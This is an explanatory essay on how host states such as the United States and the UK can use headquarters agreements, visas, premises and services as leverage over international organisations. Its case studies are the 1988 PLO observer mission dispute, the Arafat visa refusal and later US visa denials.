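# Host-country leverage over international organisations: headquarters agreements, visas and premises

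## What host states promise international organisations

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to do shared work, such as inspecting reactors or setting the rules for cross-border post. It has members, staff and a budget, but no territory. Its offices stand on land controlled by a host state, and nearly everything they need must pass through that state's territory. A delegate on the way to the UN General Assembly lands at an American airport and meets an American border officer. The meeting hall uses electricity from the city's grid, city police hold back the crowd on First Avenue, and a contractor with an unpaid bill will think first of suing in a local court.

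A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organisation and its host state that covers premises, entry, services, immunities and disputes. In *A Second Review of the Implementation of Headquarters Agreements*, written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight office, Tang (2006) examined the agreements of the UN and its sister bodies and found them more or less identical in structure and content, with few exceptions. Hosts benefit from having these organisations. Tang collected figures putting the UN bodies' yearly contribution to the host economy at about $3 billion in Geneva (2003), $582 million in Vienna (2002) and $350 million in Nairobi (2000), and he counted political prestige as a further benefit. The figures come from UN offices and Swiss authorities, who all have some interest in a large number, but even half these amounts would explain why states compete to be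 hosts.

### Two layers of law

The broader layer consists of general conventions, which protect an organisation in the many states that join them. The UN's is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, or General Convention, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) approved on 13 February 1946. A companion treaty of 1947 covers the specialised agencies, the self-governing bodies of the UN family such as the World Health Organization. Its text, reproduced in the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series*, has standard clauses, which an annex for each agency can modify.

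A headquarters agreement is the narrower kind of treaty. It binds one host and covers what only that host can supply, such as a particular plot of land, visas, police and water. The UN and the United States signed theirs on 26 June 1947 (the 1947 Agreement). Under its section 26, the 1947 Agreement and the General Convention both apply where they cover the same subject, and the 1947 Agreement prevails if they flatly conflict. The United States did not join the General Convention until 1970, so for more than two decades the 1947 Agreement was the only one of the two in force between it and the UN.

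International organisations outside the UN system often have no general convention to protect them, so they must negotiate legal protection with each country separately. The International Development Law Organization (IDLO), which helps governments with legal reform, had concluded agreements with ten countries before 2020. IDLO (2020) described these agreements as a way to reduce the legal and financial risks to its operations.

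### The General Convention

Section 2 gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process", so national courts may not try the organisation or enforce against its property. The immunity covers UN property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", including property held by a bank or shipping firm. The UN can waive its immunity, but only expressly and for a particular case, and the waiver does not extend to enforcement. A supplier whom the UN allows to sue, and who wins, still cannot have bailiffs seize the UN's cars.

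Inviolability is a separate protection, directed more at the police than at the courts. State agents may not enter, search or seize premises, property or archives without the organisation's consent. Section 3 makes UN premises inviolable and protects UN property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, whether by ministers, officials, courts or the legislature. Because the legislature is included, a host cannot make an unlawful seizure lawful by passing a statute to authorise it.

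A separate clause, section 4, protects the UN's archives, meaning its documents and records, wherever they are. A UN file in a hotel safe in Paris has the same status as one in the Secretariat building. The clause also covers documents that the UN holds for someone else. Its drafters had paper in mind in 1946, and it does not mention software or data.

Other sections exempt the UN from direct taxes, customs duties and currency controls, and let it send messages in code or by courier. Delegates to UN meetings may not be arrested while on duty. Most officials have immunity only for what they say and do in their official capacity, and the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive that immunity where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

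Because the Convention prevents people with claims against the UN from taking them to court, section 29 requires the organisation to provide other suitable ways of settling contract disputes and other private claims. It leaves the form open and does not require a tribunal or set a deadline. Under section 30, disputes between the UN and a member state about the Convention go to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Such opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies, are not normally binding, but here both sides agree in advance to treat the opinion as decisive.

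### The 1947 Agreement

The UN site in Manhattan is American soil. Section 7 puts the site, which the treaty calls the headquarters district, under the UN's control and authority, but federal, state and local law still apply there except where the treaties provide otherwise. Stealing a laptop in the Secretariat, for example, is theft under New York law, and a New York court can try the thief. Section 8 allows the UN to issue regulations for the district, which override conflicting American law there. If the UN and the United States disagree about whether there is a conflict, the UN's regulation stands until arbitrators decide.

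Under section 9 of the headquarters agreement between the United Nations and the United States, American officers may not enter the headquarters district "to perform any official duties therein" without the Secretary-General's consent. Police therefore need consent to go in and arrest a thief. The rule also covers soldiers and judicial officers, and serving a writ in the district requires the same consent. In return, the UN must keep the district from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest under American law.

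Sections 11 to 13 concern the journey to the site. Federal, state and local authorities may not put "any impediments" in the way of transit to or from the district for several classes of people:

- representatives of member states, UN and agency officials, and the families of both
- experts on mission for the UN or an agency
- accredited journalists
- representatives of non-governmental organisations with consultative status
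- anyone else whom the UN or an agency invites on official business

Section 12 applies the promise regardless of relations between the United States and the visitor's government. Under section 13, the United States may not use its immigration laws to defeat these privileges, and it must issue any visa a visitor needs free and "as promptly as possible". Outside those commitments, it keeps full control over who enters and stays. The United States also claims a right to refuse entry to UN delegates on security grounds (the security reservation), based on section 6 of the joint resolution by which Congress approved the treaty. The UN has always disputed this claim.

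The Secretary-General of the United Nations reported that the two sides negotiated at length over the privilege of residence, which covers how long visitors could stay and on what terms, before agreeing on a compromise text. Under that text, the United States may not expel a delegate for official acts. It may start deportation proceedings over abuses outside official work, with the approval of the Secretary of State and after consulting the delegate's government.

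Section 16 obliges the American authorities to police the boundary of the headquarters district and to use due diligence to prevent intrusions and nearby disturbances. Under section 17, they must use whatever powers they have to secure public services for the district on fair terms, including electricity, water, telephones and snow removal. In a shortage, they must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential federal agencies. Many of these powers belong to New York City or the state, so section 25 makes the federal government ultimately responsible for meeting all these obligations.

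Disputes that negotiation does not settle go to three arbitrators under section 21. The Secretary-General and the US Secretary of State each name one, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice appoints the third. Either side may ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion on a legal point, which the tribunal takes into account before making its final decision. However, the text does not say what happens if a party declines to name its arbitrator, and in 1988, in the dispute over the PLO's New York office, the UN had to ask the Court whether the United States was obliged to arbitrate. Everyday complaints can go through a less formal channel, the General Assembly's Host Country Committee, which hears grievances about the United States as host.

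### How far the immunities should reach

States gave the earliest international bodies immunity to keep them independent of the host state. A host that could tax, search or sue an organisation at will would have power over it that no other member had. This practice gave rise to the theory of functional necessity, which holds that immunities extend as far as the organisation's tasks require. Article 105 of the UN Charter reflects this theory, granting the UN the privileges "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". *The Legal Position of Intergovernmental Organizations*, the first English-language treatise to build the whole subject on this idea, limits what an organisation may claim to what is strictly necessary.

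So stated, the principle provides no way to measure need. It leaves open whether the UN strictly needs a given speaker in the hall when a video link exists, or whether a forestry institute needs tax-free furniture for its staff. An organisation will interpret need more broadly than its host, and both can appeal to the same words. In *The Transformation of International Organizations Law*, on EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Jan Klabbers grants that functionalism dominates the law on organisations' powers and immunities, but complains that lawyers know little about how the theory works or where it is weak. Section 27 of the 1947 Agreement does favour the UN, because it requires readers to interpret the treaty so that the UN can "fully and efficiently" do its work.

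Hosts still have decent reasons to want limits. If an organisation's driver knocks down a pedestrian, the victim is usually a citizen of the host state, and immunity can leave that person with nobody to sue. Nollkaemper (2015) observes that people who want to sue organisations over alleged breaches of international law almost never get the remedy they seek. *Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law* traces this neglect of outsiders to the way lawyers first pictured these organisations, as agents of the states that set them up, so that only the relation between the states and their agent mattered. A host government cannot ignore outsiders so easily, because they live there and vote. It also has to control its border, catch fugitives and protect its tax base, and it will want a way to respond when an organisation's work conflicts with its own security.

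### Five levers

The promises in these treaties cover five things that a host controls and an organisation lacks. Each gives the host leverage, because the host can make the organisation's work harder by acting or, often, just by doing nothing.

Control over entry is the form of leverage that hosts can use farthest from the headquarters. A consulate abroad can refuse a delegate's visa, or delay a decision until the meeting is over, without any officer entering the headquarters district. *Secretary of State Rubio Denies and Revokes Visas for Palestinian Delegation* (2026), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that nobody knows the full number of US refusals, partly because some take the form of delay. The Indian Express (2026) reported in September that the United States had denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation for the second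 year running.

The treaties make an organisation's premises inviolable, which forbids the host state from sending its agents in. They also oblige the host to protect the premises, because it could otherwise withdraw its police and let a mob attack. The organisation's own guards and fence would do little against a determined state.

Promises about services are less direct because private or municipal companies often supply the electricity and phone lines, so the host government can promise only to use its influence over them. If an organisation loses power, it may have trouble showing whether the cause was a storm, a billing dispute or a request from a ministry.

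A treaty promise often needs a domestic statute or order before local courts and officials will apply it, and the legislature may be slow to act or may later pass a law that conflicts with the treaty. The host also regulates the banks, landlords and software suppliers the organisation deals with. These firms have no immunity of their own, so a government that is barred from interfering with the organisation's property can still forbid a company to do business with it.

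Headquarters agreements vary most in the terms on which the host provides land and buildings. Tang found that some organisations build or rent at their own expense and pay for all major repairs. Others have their premises free or at a nominal rent, and their hosts usually pay for major repairs too and in a few cases supply furniture and gardening. Other arrangements fall between these extremes, including free land, cheap loans, subsidised rents and shared repair bills. More generous terms make an organisation more dependent on the host, so one in a free building has the most to lose if the host changes its mind.

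In New York, a plan to help the UN fell through without anyone breaking a promise. The city considered putting up a new building where UN staff could work while the organisation refurbished its headquarters. UN members welcomed the idea in 2002, but according to Tang its later failure hurt the whole refurbishment plan. In 2005 the United States formally offered a $1.2 billion loan at 5.54 per cent over up to 30 years. Tang politely expressed the hope that it would improve these terms.

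### A recent agreement: the UK and the European Forest Institute

Tang noticed that neither hosts nor organisations want to reopen old headquarters agreements, because renegotiation means going back to parliaments with no certainty about the result. Instead, they update the old texts with supplementary agreements and exchanges of letters. To see what a host will promise today, one has to look at an agreement with a new arrival, such as the European Forest Institute, a research and policy body based on a 2003 convention. The Institute wanted an office in London and signed the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Host Country Agreement* (2024) with the UK on 19 and 20 March 2024. The UK published the agreement in April 2026 as *UK/European Forest Institute* (2026) in its Treaty Series, which is for treaties in force.

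Putting the agreement into effect required several pieces of domestic legislation. The International Organisations Act 1968 sets the maximum privileges and immunities that any organisation may receive, and ministers then decide by order which of these each body gets. The minister, Baroness Chapman, told the Lords that the institute's package was "bespoke" and that the exclusion of motor accidents and traffic offences was now standard (Hansard, 2024). *The European Forest Institute (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2024* could not take effect before the treaty did. Scotland needed a separate order to confer the privileges there, as the Scottish Parliament's *Subordinate Legislation* paper on it explains.

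The text exempts board members, representatives of member states, staff and their dependants from immigration restrictions, unless they are British nationals or permanent residents. British officials need the head of office's permission to enter the premises. They may presume it in a fire or another emergency that calls for prompt action, but must leave if the head of office asks them to. The principles for the International Criminal Court's (ICC) headquarters agreement with the Netherlands had much the same wording, so the wording is standard. "Premises" means buildings "as agreed with the UK", so a building the UK has not agreed to is not inviolable.

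The definition of archives includes computer programmes and "discs or tapes containing data belonging to, or held by" the institute. It is open-ended, so it presumably covers newer forms of storage too. The institute may encrypt its official communications, and the UK may not intercept them. The institute's property is immune from freezing as well as from older kinds of seizure.

The institute's immunity in court is narrower than the UN's. It does not apply when the institute waives it, or to claims for damage from vehicle accidents, the enforcement of arbitration awards where the institute had agreed to arbitrate, or counterclaims in cases the institute itself brings. These exceptions seem intended to protect people such as injured pedestrians and unpaid contractors.

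The promise on services is also weaker. The UK undertakes to use "reasonable endeavours to facilitate" their supply, at the institute's cost, and owes "information and support" if they are interrupted. The agreement has no equivalent of the 1947 promise of equal rank with essential government agencies. No clause commits the UK to provide land, a building or a rent subsidy, so the institute is among the organisations that house themselves.

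Under Article 13, the broadest sentence in the agreement, nothing in the agreement affects the UK's right to take "measures it considers useful to safeguard national security or maintain law and order". The UK need only consider a measure useful, which is a lower bar than necessity. Read literally, the article takes precedence over the inviolability of the premises and the archives. The organisation accepted this exception by signing the agreement, whereas the American security reservation rests on a resolution of Congress that the UN has never accepted as a limit on the treaty.

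But the institute got a better arbitration clause than the UN has. Each side names an arbitrator within two months, and those two pick a president. If the appointments are still incomplete three months after notice of the request for arbitration, either side may ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to make them, so the UK cannot block a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. The rules on ending the agreement also favour the institute. The UK has no right to terminate on notice, and the agreement ends by mutual consent or lapses after the institute moves its office out of the country. Section 23 of the 1947 Agreement gives the UN a similar assurance that its seat will stay in New York until the UN decides to move it.

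## The United States and the PLO in 1988

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the movement that claimed to represent the Palestinian people, was neither a state nor a UN member when the General Assembly invited it on 22 November 1974 to take part in its sessions as an observer. The PLO then opened an observer mission at 115 East 65th Street in Manhattan. This was outside the headquarters district, so the rule that keeps American officers off the UN site did not apply to it. The mission had to rely on sections 11 to 13 of the 1947 Agreement, which concern the transit and entry of people the UN invites.

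In 1974 the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, asked a federal court to stop the government from giving visas to PLO members. The court refused because of the 1947 Agreement. The visas restricted PLO staff to within 25 miles of Columbus Circle. The PLO mission then worked undisturbed for more than a decade.

### Congress orders the mission to close

In October 1986 members of Congress asked the State Department to shut the PLO's offices in the United States. Feeling against the PLO was strong after Palestinian gunmen murdered an American passenger on the cruise ship Achille Lauro the year before. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States had to let the PLO mission's staff enter and stay, but could exclude any representative directly implicated in terrorist acts. That exception became important two years later.

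According to *An International Farce* (1989), an article by the Yale law professor Reisman, the Reagan administration ordered the PLO in September 1987 to close a separate information office in Washington, hoping to placate Congress. The concession failed, and on 8 October Senator Charles Grassley attached the Anti-Terrorism Act to a State Department spending bill on the Senate floor, without committee hearings. Both houses passed it in mid-December, and President Reagan signed it on 22 December.

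The Act (U.S. Congress, 1987) made it unlawful to "establish or maintain an office" in the United States for the PLO, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The ban was to take effect 90 days after signature, on 21 March 1988.

The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) shows how far the executive branch agreed with the UN at this stage. On 5 January Herbert Okun, the acting American representative at the UN, wrote that applying the Act to the mission would be contrary to US obligations under the 1947 Agreement. The administration meant to use the 90 days to persuade Congress to change its position. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar wanted an assurance that the mission would be left alone. Okun's letter did not give one, so on 14 January Pérez de Cuéllar invoked section 21, the Agreement's arbitration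 clause.

American officials discussed the cost, location and rules of a possible arbitration only informally. The UN named its arbitrator on 11 February, but the United States did not name one. On 2 March the General Assembly voted 143 to 0 to ask the International Court of Justice whether the United States was obliged to arbitrate. The American delegation took no part in the vote and called the session premature because Washington had not yet decided whether to enforce the Act.

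On 11 March 1988 the United States told the UN that Attorney General Edwin Meese had concluded that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 required him to close the PLO's observer mission in New York, "irrespective of any obligations the United States may have" under the 1947 Headquarters Agreement. It also said that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose". On 22 March the Justice Department sued the PLO in federal court in New York and promised not to close the mission while the case was pending. The General Assembly voted 148 to 2 the next day to ask the United States to name its arbitrator.

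### The Court's answer on arbitration

The Assembly had asked a narrow question, so the judges had to decide only whether there was a dispute of the kind section 21 covers, meaning one about the interpretation or application of the 1947 Agreement that negotiation had not settled. They expressly left the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would break the Agreement. Reisman credits the judges with finding a violation, which goes further than the opinion does.

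It was not obvious that a dispute existed, because the UN and the United States barely disagreed about what the treaty meant. The State Department had read it the same way as the UN, but the United States acted against that reading anyway. The Court held that when one party protests that another is breaking a treaty, there can be a dispute even if the accused party offers no legal defence. The judges cited their 1980 ruling on the American hostages in Tehran, a case the United States had brought against an Iranian government that never appeared to defend itself.

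The United States objected that the matter was premature because the mission was still open and the New York court might rule that it could not be closed. The International Court of Justice answered that a dispute can arise over a decision before anyone carries it out. It also held that the UN did not have to wait for the American courts, since section 21 exists to settle disputes with the host without going to national courts first. The New York suit could not replace the section 21 process, because the suit's purpose was to enforce the Act and the UN had never agreed to settle the matter there.

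On 26 April, 55 days after the Assembly's request, all fifteen judges, including the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, held that the United States was obliged to arbitrate. They added that a state cannot set its own law above a treaty it has joined, citing an 1872 arbitration between Britain and the United States.

The United States still did not name an arbitrator. An assistant attorney general had announced on 11 March that the government would take part in neither an arbitration nor the proceedings at the Court, although it did send the judges a short written statement. The government held that the Act had superseded the 1947 Agreement wherever the two conflicted, so no international ruling could change what the Attorney General had to do. Edmund Palmieri, the federal judge in New York hearing the Justice Department's case, had to decide whether that was correct under American law.

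### United States v. PLO

Palmieri's opinion of 29 June 1988 appears in full in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, issued that September. He held that the PLO could be sued in New York, where it kept an office and staff. The PLO argued that the duty to arbitrate deprived him of jurisdiction. The UN and the New York City bar association, which both filed briefs without becoming parties, suggested that he defer to the opinion from The Hague, but he declined.

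The judge declined to order arbitration. The case was between the United States and the PLO, and section 21 of the headquarters agreement covers only disputes between the United States and the UN. More fundamentally, he held that an American court has no power to order the government into an international arbitration, because how the country honours its treaty commitments is a political question that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He also refused to wait for arbitrators who had not yet been appointed, since interpreting an American statute was his job.

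The US Constitution makes both statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land but does not rank them. In the nineteenth century the Supreme Court therefore ruled that when a statute and a treaty conflict, the later one prevails, so a new statute can override an old treaty within the United States. The treaty still binds the country internationally, but American officials and courts follow the statute. Meese relied on this rule when he told the PLO that Congress had chosen to ban its offices "irrespective of international law".

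Palmieri accepted that Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. But he held that a statute does this only if it cannot be reconciled with the treaty and Congress has clearly shown that it means to supersede the treaty. Otherwise, a court must interpret the statute consistently with the treaty, a principle that goes back to an 1804 Supreme Court decision.

He illustrated the point with two cases about Chinese labourers. In 1884 the Supreme Court read an immigration statute narrowly, against its apparent meaning, so that it would not violate a treaty with China. Congress amended the statute four years later to undo that decision, and in 1889 the Court enforced the amended version over the treaty. Judges will try hard to read a statute as consistent with a treaty, but Congress can always override the treaty by making its intention clear.

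Palmieri then had to show that the 1947 Agreement protected the mission. The Agreement provides for the transit and entry of invited persons but does not mention offices. He reasoned that an observer could hardly do the work without an office, and that section 13 suggests a continuing presence because it also limits the use of American law over residence. Practice supported him too, since the United States had accepted observer missions in New York for forty years and had treated the PLO's mission as covered by the treaty for fourteen.

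He gave three reasons for doubting that Congress had clearly chosen to override this obligation:

- The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the 1947 Agreement, though officials had warned Congress repeatedly about the conflict.
- The "notwithstanding" clause referred to any provision of law, but not to treaties. Elsewhere in the same spending bill Congress had written "United States law (including any treaty)", so it knew how to include them.
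- No member of Congress had said outright that the Act should supersede the treaty. Most of those who discussed the matter denied that there was a conflict.

Judge Palmieri concluded that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 was valid but did not apply to the PLO's observer mission to the United Nations. The government could still use the Act against other PLO activity in the United States.

Palmieri's reading that the Act did not apply to the mission was generous, and some of the evidence against it is in his own footnotes. When negotiators from the two houses settled the final text, the House side voted 11 to 8 against exempting the mission, which suggests they expected the Act to apply to it. The International Court of Justice had described closing the mission as the Act's "chief, if not its sole, objective". Reisman, who thought the closure illegal, wrote that Congress had unquestionably intended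 it.

Palmieri's third reason holds up best against these objections. Many members of Congress wanted the office shut, but their speeches suggest that they thought the treaty allowed it. Representative Dan Burton told the House that observer missions had "zero" rights under the 1947 Agreement. Under the rule Palmieri applied, a statute overrides a treaty only if Congress decided to break the treaty, and members who thought the treaty didn't protect the office had not decided to do so. Reisman would have questioned the rule itself. He thought nineteenth-century judges had devised it for treaties between two states, and that nobody at the Justice Department seemed to have asked whether it should let Congress override commitments to a body representing nearly every state.

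The Justice Department had 60 days to appeal. Even while suing under the Act, it had told Congress in May that it supported, with modifications, a bill to repeal the Act. On 29 August, as the time ran out, the department announced that it would not appeal. The Secretary-General welcomed the decision, and the United Nations regarded the dispute as over.

### One hundred days

The ban took effect on 21 March, and Palmieri ruled 100 days later, on 29 June. The international and domestic remedies proceeded at the same time.

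| Date in 1988 | Event | Days from 21 March |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Secretary-General invokes section 21 | 67 before |
| 11 February | UN names its arbitrator | 39 before |
| 2 March | Assembly asks the International Court of Justice for an opinion | 19 before |
| 21 March | Anti-Terrorism Act takes effect | 0 |
| 22 March | Justice Department sues the PLO | 1 after |
| 26 April | Court says the United States must arbitrate | 36 after |
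| 29 June | Palmieri rules that the Act does not reach the mission | 100 after |
| 29 August | Justice Department announces that it will not appeal | 161 after |

The UN started the arbitration procedure more than two months before the ban took effect, and it won a unanimous opinion from the International Court of Justice. But the arbitration never took place, and a US judge instead protected the mission by interpreting a US statute.

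The Justice Department's own choices also helped keep the mission open. It stayed open for those 100 days because the department chose to sue before enforcing the closure, and afterwards because the department chose not to appeal. A more determined government could have enforced the closure immediately and appealed the ruling.

Congress could have supplied the words that Palmieri found missing, and it did so in another context less than two years later. *Secretary of State Rubio Denies and Revokes Visas for Palestinian Delegation* notes that a statute of February 1990 bars entry to certain "representatives" to the UN who may threaten national security, and that it applies notwithstanding the headquarters agreement. Palmieri's method would give a judge little room to interpret such a statute as subject to the agreement.

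### Arafat asks for a visa

The mission's victory left open whether Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, could visit it. The General Assembly was to debate Palestine at the end of 1988, and Arafat wanted to open the discussion in person. The Palestine National Council, the movement's parliament, had just met in Algiers and taken decisions that many governments saw as a move towards peace. Britain's delegate at the UN called them a modest but significant step.

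The PLO sent its request to the Secretary-General on 8 November. The UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, handed it to Okun in person the next day and told him he thought sections 11 to 13 applied. *U.S. Won't Say Whether It Plans to Grant Yasir Arafat a Visa*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, described a letter in which 51 senators urged Shultz to refuse the visa. They wanted Arafat first to recognise Israel's right to exist and accept two Security Council resolutions, which were the American conditions for talking to the PLO and did not concern any danger he might pose in New York.

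Shultz refused Arafat's visa on Saturday 26 November. Arafat was due to speak the following Thursday. According to the Los Angeles Times report *U.S. Rejects Arafat Bid to Visit U.N.* (1988), the State Department said that units of Fatah, the main group within the PLO, had carried out terrorist attacks on Americans. It called Arafat an accessory who knew about the attacks, approved of them and helped with them.

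The Host Country Committee met twice on the Monday, and an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) records the discussion. France, Spain, China and the Soviet Union were among the states that asked the United States to reconsider. Costa Rica did too, though it said it understood the American reasons, and Britain hoped that someone would find a way for Arafat to speak. According to the chairman's summary, the vast majority of speakers thought the refusal violated the 1947 Agreement.

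### The argument over section 6

The United States did not dispute that it had to admit people the UN invited, but it argued that this obligation had always come with a security exception. When Congress authorised the 1947 Agreement by joint resolution, it added section 6, under which nothing in the Agreement diminishes the American right "to safeguard its own security". In the November 1947 note that brought the Agreement into force, the United States said it would apply the Agreement subject to that resolution, so in its view the UN knew the terms when it took the site.

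The American delegate also appealed to past practice, telling the committee that the United States had refused visas on security grounds in 1954 to an Iranian convicted of trying to kill the Shah, and later to people involved in the Tehran hostage-taking. She listed further refusals in seven of the years from 1981 to 1988 and said that the UN had not objected. She cited evidence that the PLO had attacked Americans after renouncing terrorism in 1985, and that Arafat had known and approved. The PLO could still put its views to the Assembly through its other representatives.

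Fleischhauer replied the same day, in a statement that the UN issued in a separate paper also titled *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). He pointed out that the 1947 Agreement contains no security reservation. Section 13 leaves the United States in control of its borders "except as provided" in that section, which provides for the entry of the UN's guests. The UN had disputed the legal force of section 6 since at least 1953, but he thought he could win without reopening that argument. Section 6 itself makes an exception for the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the route there, and Arafat had not asked to go anywhere else.

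He also denied that the UN had accepted the earlier refusals. When the UN had not insisted on a visa, he said, it was because the government concerned had chosen not to pursue the matter.

Much depends on the reading of one sentence in section 6. It preserves a right "to safeguard its own security and completely to control the entrance of aliens" into American territory, but excepts the UN site and the way to it. Fleischhauer read the exception as limiting both the right to safeguard security and the right to control entry. But the words "other than the headquarters district" describe the territory that aliens may not enter freely, so they most naturally apply to the control of entry. Security comes earlier in the sentence and has no geographical limit attached.

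The drafting history supports the same reading. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's first version reserved only control over entry to territory outside the UN area. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then added the words about security. These would have added nothing if they covered only the same territory, because the United States already had complete control there. On the wording alone, then, the American claim that some security power covers the road to the UN is stronger than Fleischhauer allowed.

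The right in section 6 is a right to safeguard security, so the government can use it only when there is some danger to guard against, not to refuse anyone it dislikes. Section 6 is also part of an act of Congress. It governs how American officials read the treaty, but whether it also binds the UN depends on what the United States and the UN agreed in 1947.

*The Arafat Visa Affair* (1989), also by Reisman, seeks the answer in how the two sides handled the problem when it first arose. In 1953 two organisations with consultative status at the UN, a women's federation and a trade union federation, chose representatives for a meeting of the Commission on the Status of Women. The United States raised security objections, and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld negotiated. A State Department paper from that year called it "highly desirable" to agree with him on a practical solution instead of arguing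 about the scope of section 6. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, privately thought the Secretary-General would have a persuasive case if the question went to the Assembly.

Hammarskjöld reported that the 1947 Agreement contained no reservation on transit to the headquarters. But he accepted that the United States could exclude someone if there was clear and convincing evidence that the person meant to use the trip as a cover for activities against American security. The United States assured him that it would consult him in serious cases and keep him as fully informed as possible.

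Reisman treats this as an informal understanding that allows the host to keep out people who pose a genuine threat. He finds section 6 consistent with the 1947 Agreement, so he does not need to decide whether an act of Congress could alter the treaty. His view fits the wording better than the full position of either the US government or the UN, because it gives effect to the security half of the sentence and still leaves the UN's guests with a right of entry that the host cannot cancel at will.

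Its weakness is that it rests largely on an unwritten bargain that the two sides never understood in quite the same way. Hammarskjöld stated the demanding standard of evidence as the UN's position, while the Americans, at least in Fleischhauer's account, promised to consult. Reisman himself noted that by the 1980s the United States seemed to reject any outside judgment on its security decisions. He thought the host's right to protect itself had survived, but was less sure about the procedure meant to limit that right.

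The security reservation did not justify denying Arafat a visa, even on the interpretation most favourable to the United States. The State Department made the serious accusation that he supported terrorism abroad, but it did not claim that he would do anything in New York except address the Assembly. According to Fleischhauer, it also did not consult the Secretary-General beforehand. In June, Palmieri had similarly held in a footnote that the reservation could not justify closing the PLO mission, because the government's lawyer had conceded in court that there was no evidence of the mission misusing its position at the UN.

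The United States may sometimes refuse a visa on security grounds. An article on Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues this against observers who concluded from the affair that it never may. Reisman's reading supports the article on this point, since a host does not have to admit a delegate who is coming to plant a bomb.

### The Assembly goes to Geneva

The General Assembly adopted a resolution that endorsed Fleischhauer's opinion, found that the United States had violated the 1947 Agreement, and set a deadline for it to change its position. Only the United States and Israel voted against the resolution. By 2 December, the United States had declined to change its position.

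No legal procedure could have helped in time, because the visa was refused only five days before Arafat was due to speak. Palmieri had taken 100 days to rule on the mission, even with both sides hurrying, and the International Court of Justice had taken 55 days to decide only that there should be an arbitration.

The Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Switzerland would let Arafat in. *The Day the UN General Assembly Abandoned its New York City Home* (Inter Press Service, 2022) describes this as a first in UN history. Arafat, who had last addressed the Assembly in New York in 1974, told the delegates it had never occurred to him that their second meeting would be in "the hospitable city of Geneva".

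On 14 December Arafat made a further statement that met the American conditions for direct talks, and Washington agreed to open them. Many people who had condemned the visa refusal began to see it as skilful diplomacy. This alarmed Reisman, who thought a violation that appeared to have worked was more likely to serve as a precedent. He wanted the illegality on record before the United States or another host state cited the Arafat case to justify another refusal.

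## US visa denials since 2014 and the UN Host Country Committee

In April 2014 the United States refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for ambassador to the UN. Members of Congress objected to his links with the students who had seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Aboutalebi said he had only translated for them. The public case against him concerned those past events rather than anything he might do in New York.

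A February 1990 statute already required the president to keep out UN representatives who had spied on the United States or its allies and who might threaten national security. Both houses of Congress reacted quickly, voting without opposition to make the statute cover terrorist activity as well as spying. President Barack Obama signed the bill on 18 April but wrote that he would treat it as advisory wherever it interfered with his constitutional discretion to receive or reject ambassadors. His officials had already announced that Aboutalebi would not get a visa, and Iran eventually sent someone else.

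The United States kept out Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, in January 2020 without giving the other delegations a specific reason. Zarif wanted to attend a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on 9 January, six days after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Iran told the Host Country Committee that it had applied on 20 December, the day its invitation arrived. According to the Committee's 2020 report, the American delegate replied that visa records were confidential. He added only that the safety of American citizens was paramount and that every application needed a proper review. Iran's delegate complained that the United States had sent its answer to the UN Secretariat instead of Iran's mission.

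The United States gave a fuller explanation in Russia's case. In February 2020 Russia complained that 18 of its representatives had received no visas for the General Assembly session that began the previous autumn. The United States said it had issued more than 160. By 2023 the American delegate was telling the Committee that Russia's visa problems resulted directly from its use of diplomatic visas as cover for espionage. According to the United Nations report for that year, he also said that Russia sent far more applications than any other country, put forward people whom the United States had already refused, and had cut the staff of the American embassy in Moscow.

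Of the grounds for denying visas, espionage comes closest to meeting the test Hammarskjöld set in 1953, which allowed the host to exclude someone who meant to use the trip as cover for acts against its security. But Hammarskjöld wanted clear and convincing evidence about the particular person, which a general complaint about Russian spying doesn't provide. Russia's delegate asked whether the accusation extended to ministers and professors. The embassy staffing dispute is an even weaker reason, because section 12 of the 1947 Agreement requires the United States to let delegates through regardless of its relations with their government.

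### The Palestinian delegation in 2025

In late August 2025, shortly before the General Assembly opened, the State Department denied and revoked visas for members of the PLO and officials of the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. The Straits Times' *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*, a Reuters report, gives the American estimate that the decision affected Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and about 80 others. The department said both bodies had failed to keep their commitments and undermined the prospects for peace. It objected in particular to Palestinian appeals to international courts.

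The department made an exception for staff of the Palestinians' resident mission in New York, who received waivers because of the 1947 Agreement. That exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, because Sections 11 to 13 protect the travel of anyone the UN invites on official business and do not distinguish resident envoys from visiting presidents. The United States could reply, as it did over Arafat in 1988, that the Palestinians still had a representative. But the host would then be partly choosing who that representative is, and Russia's delegate had good grounds for telling the Committee in 2023 that a government decides for itself whom to send.

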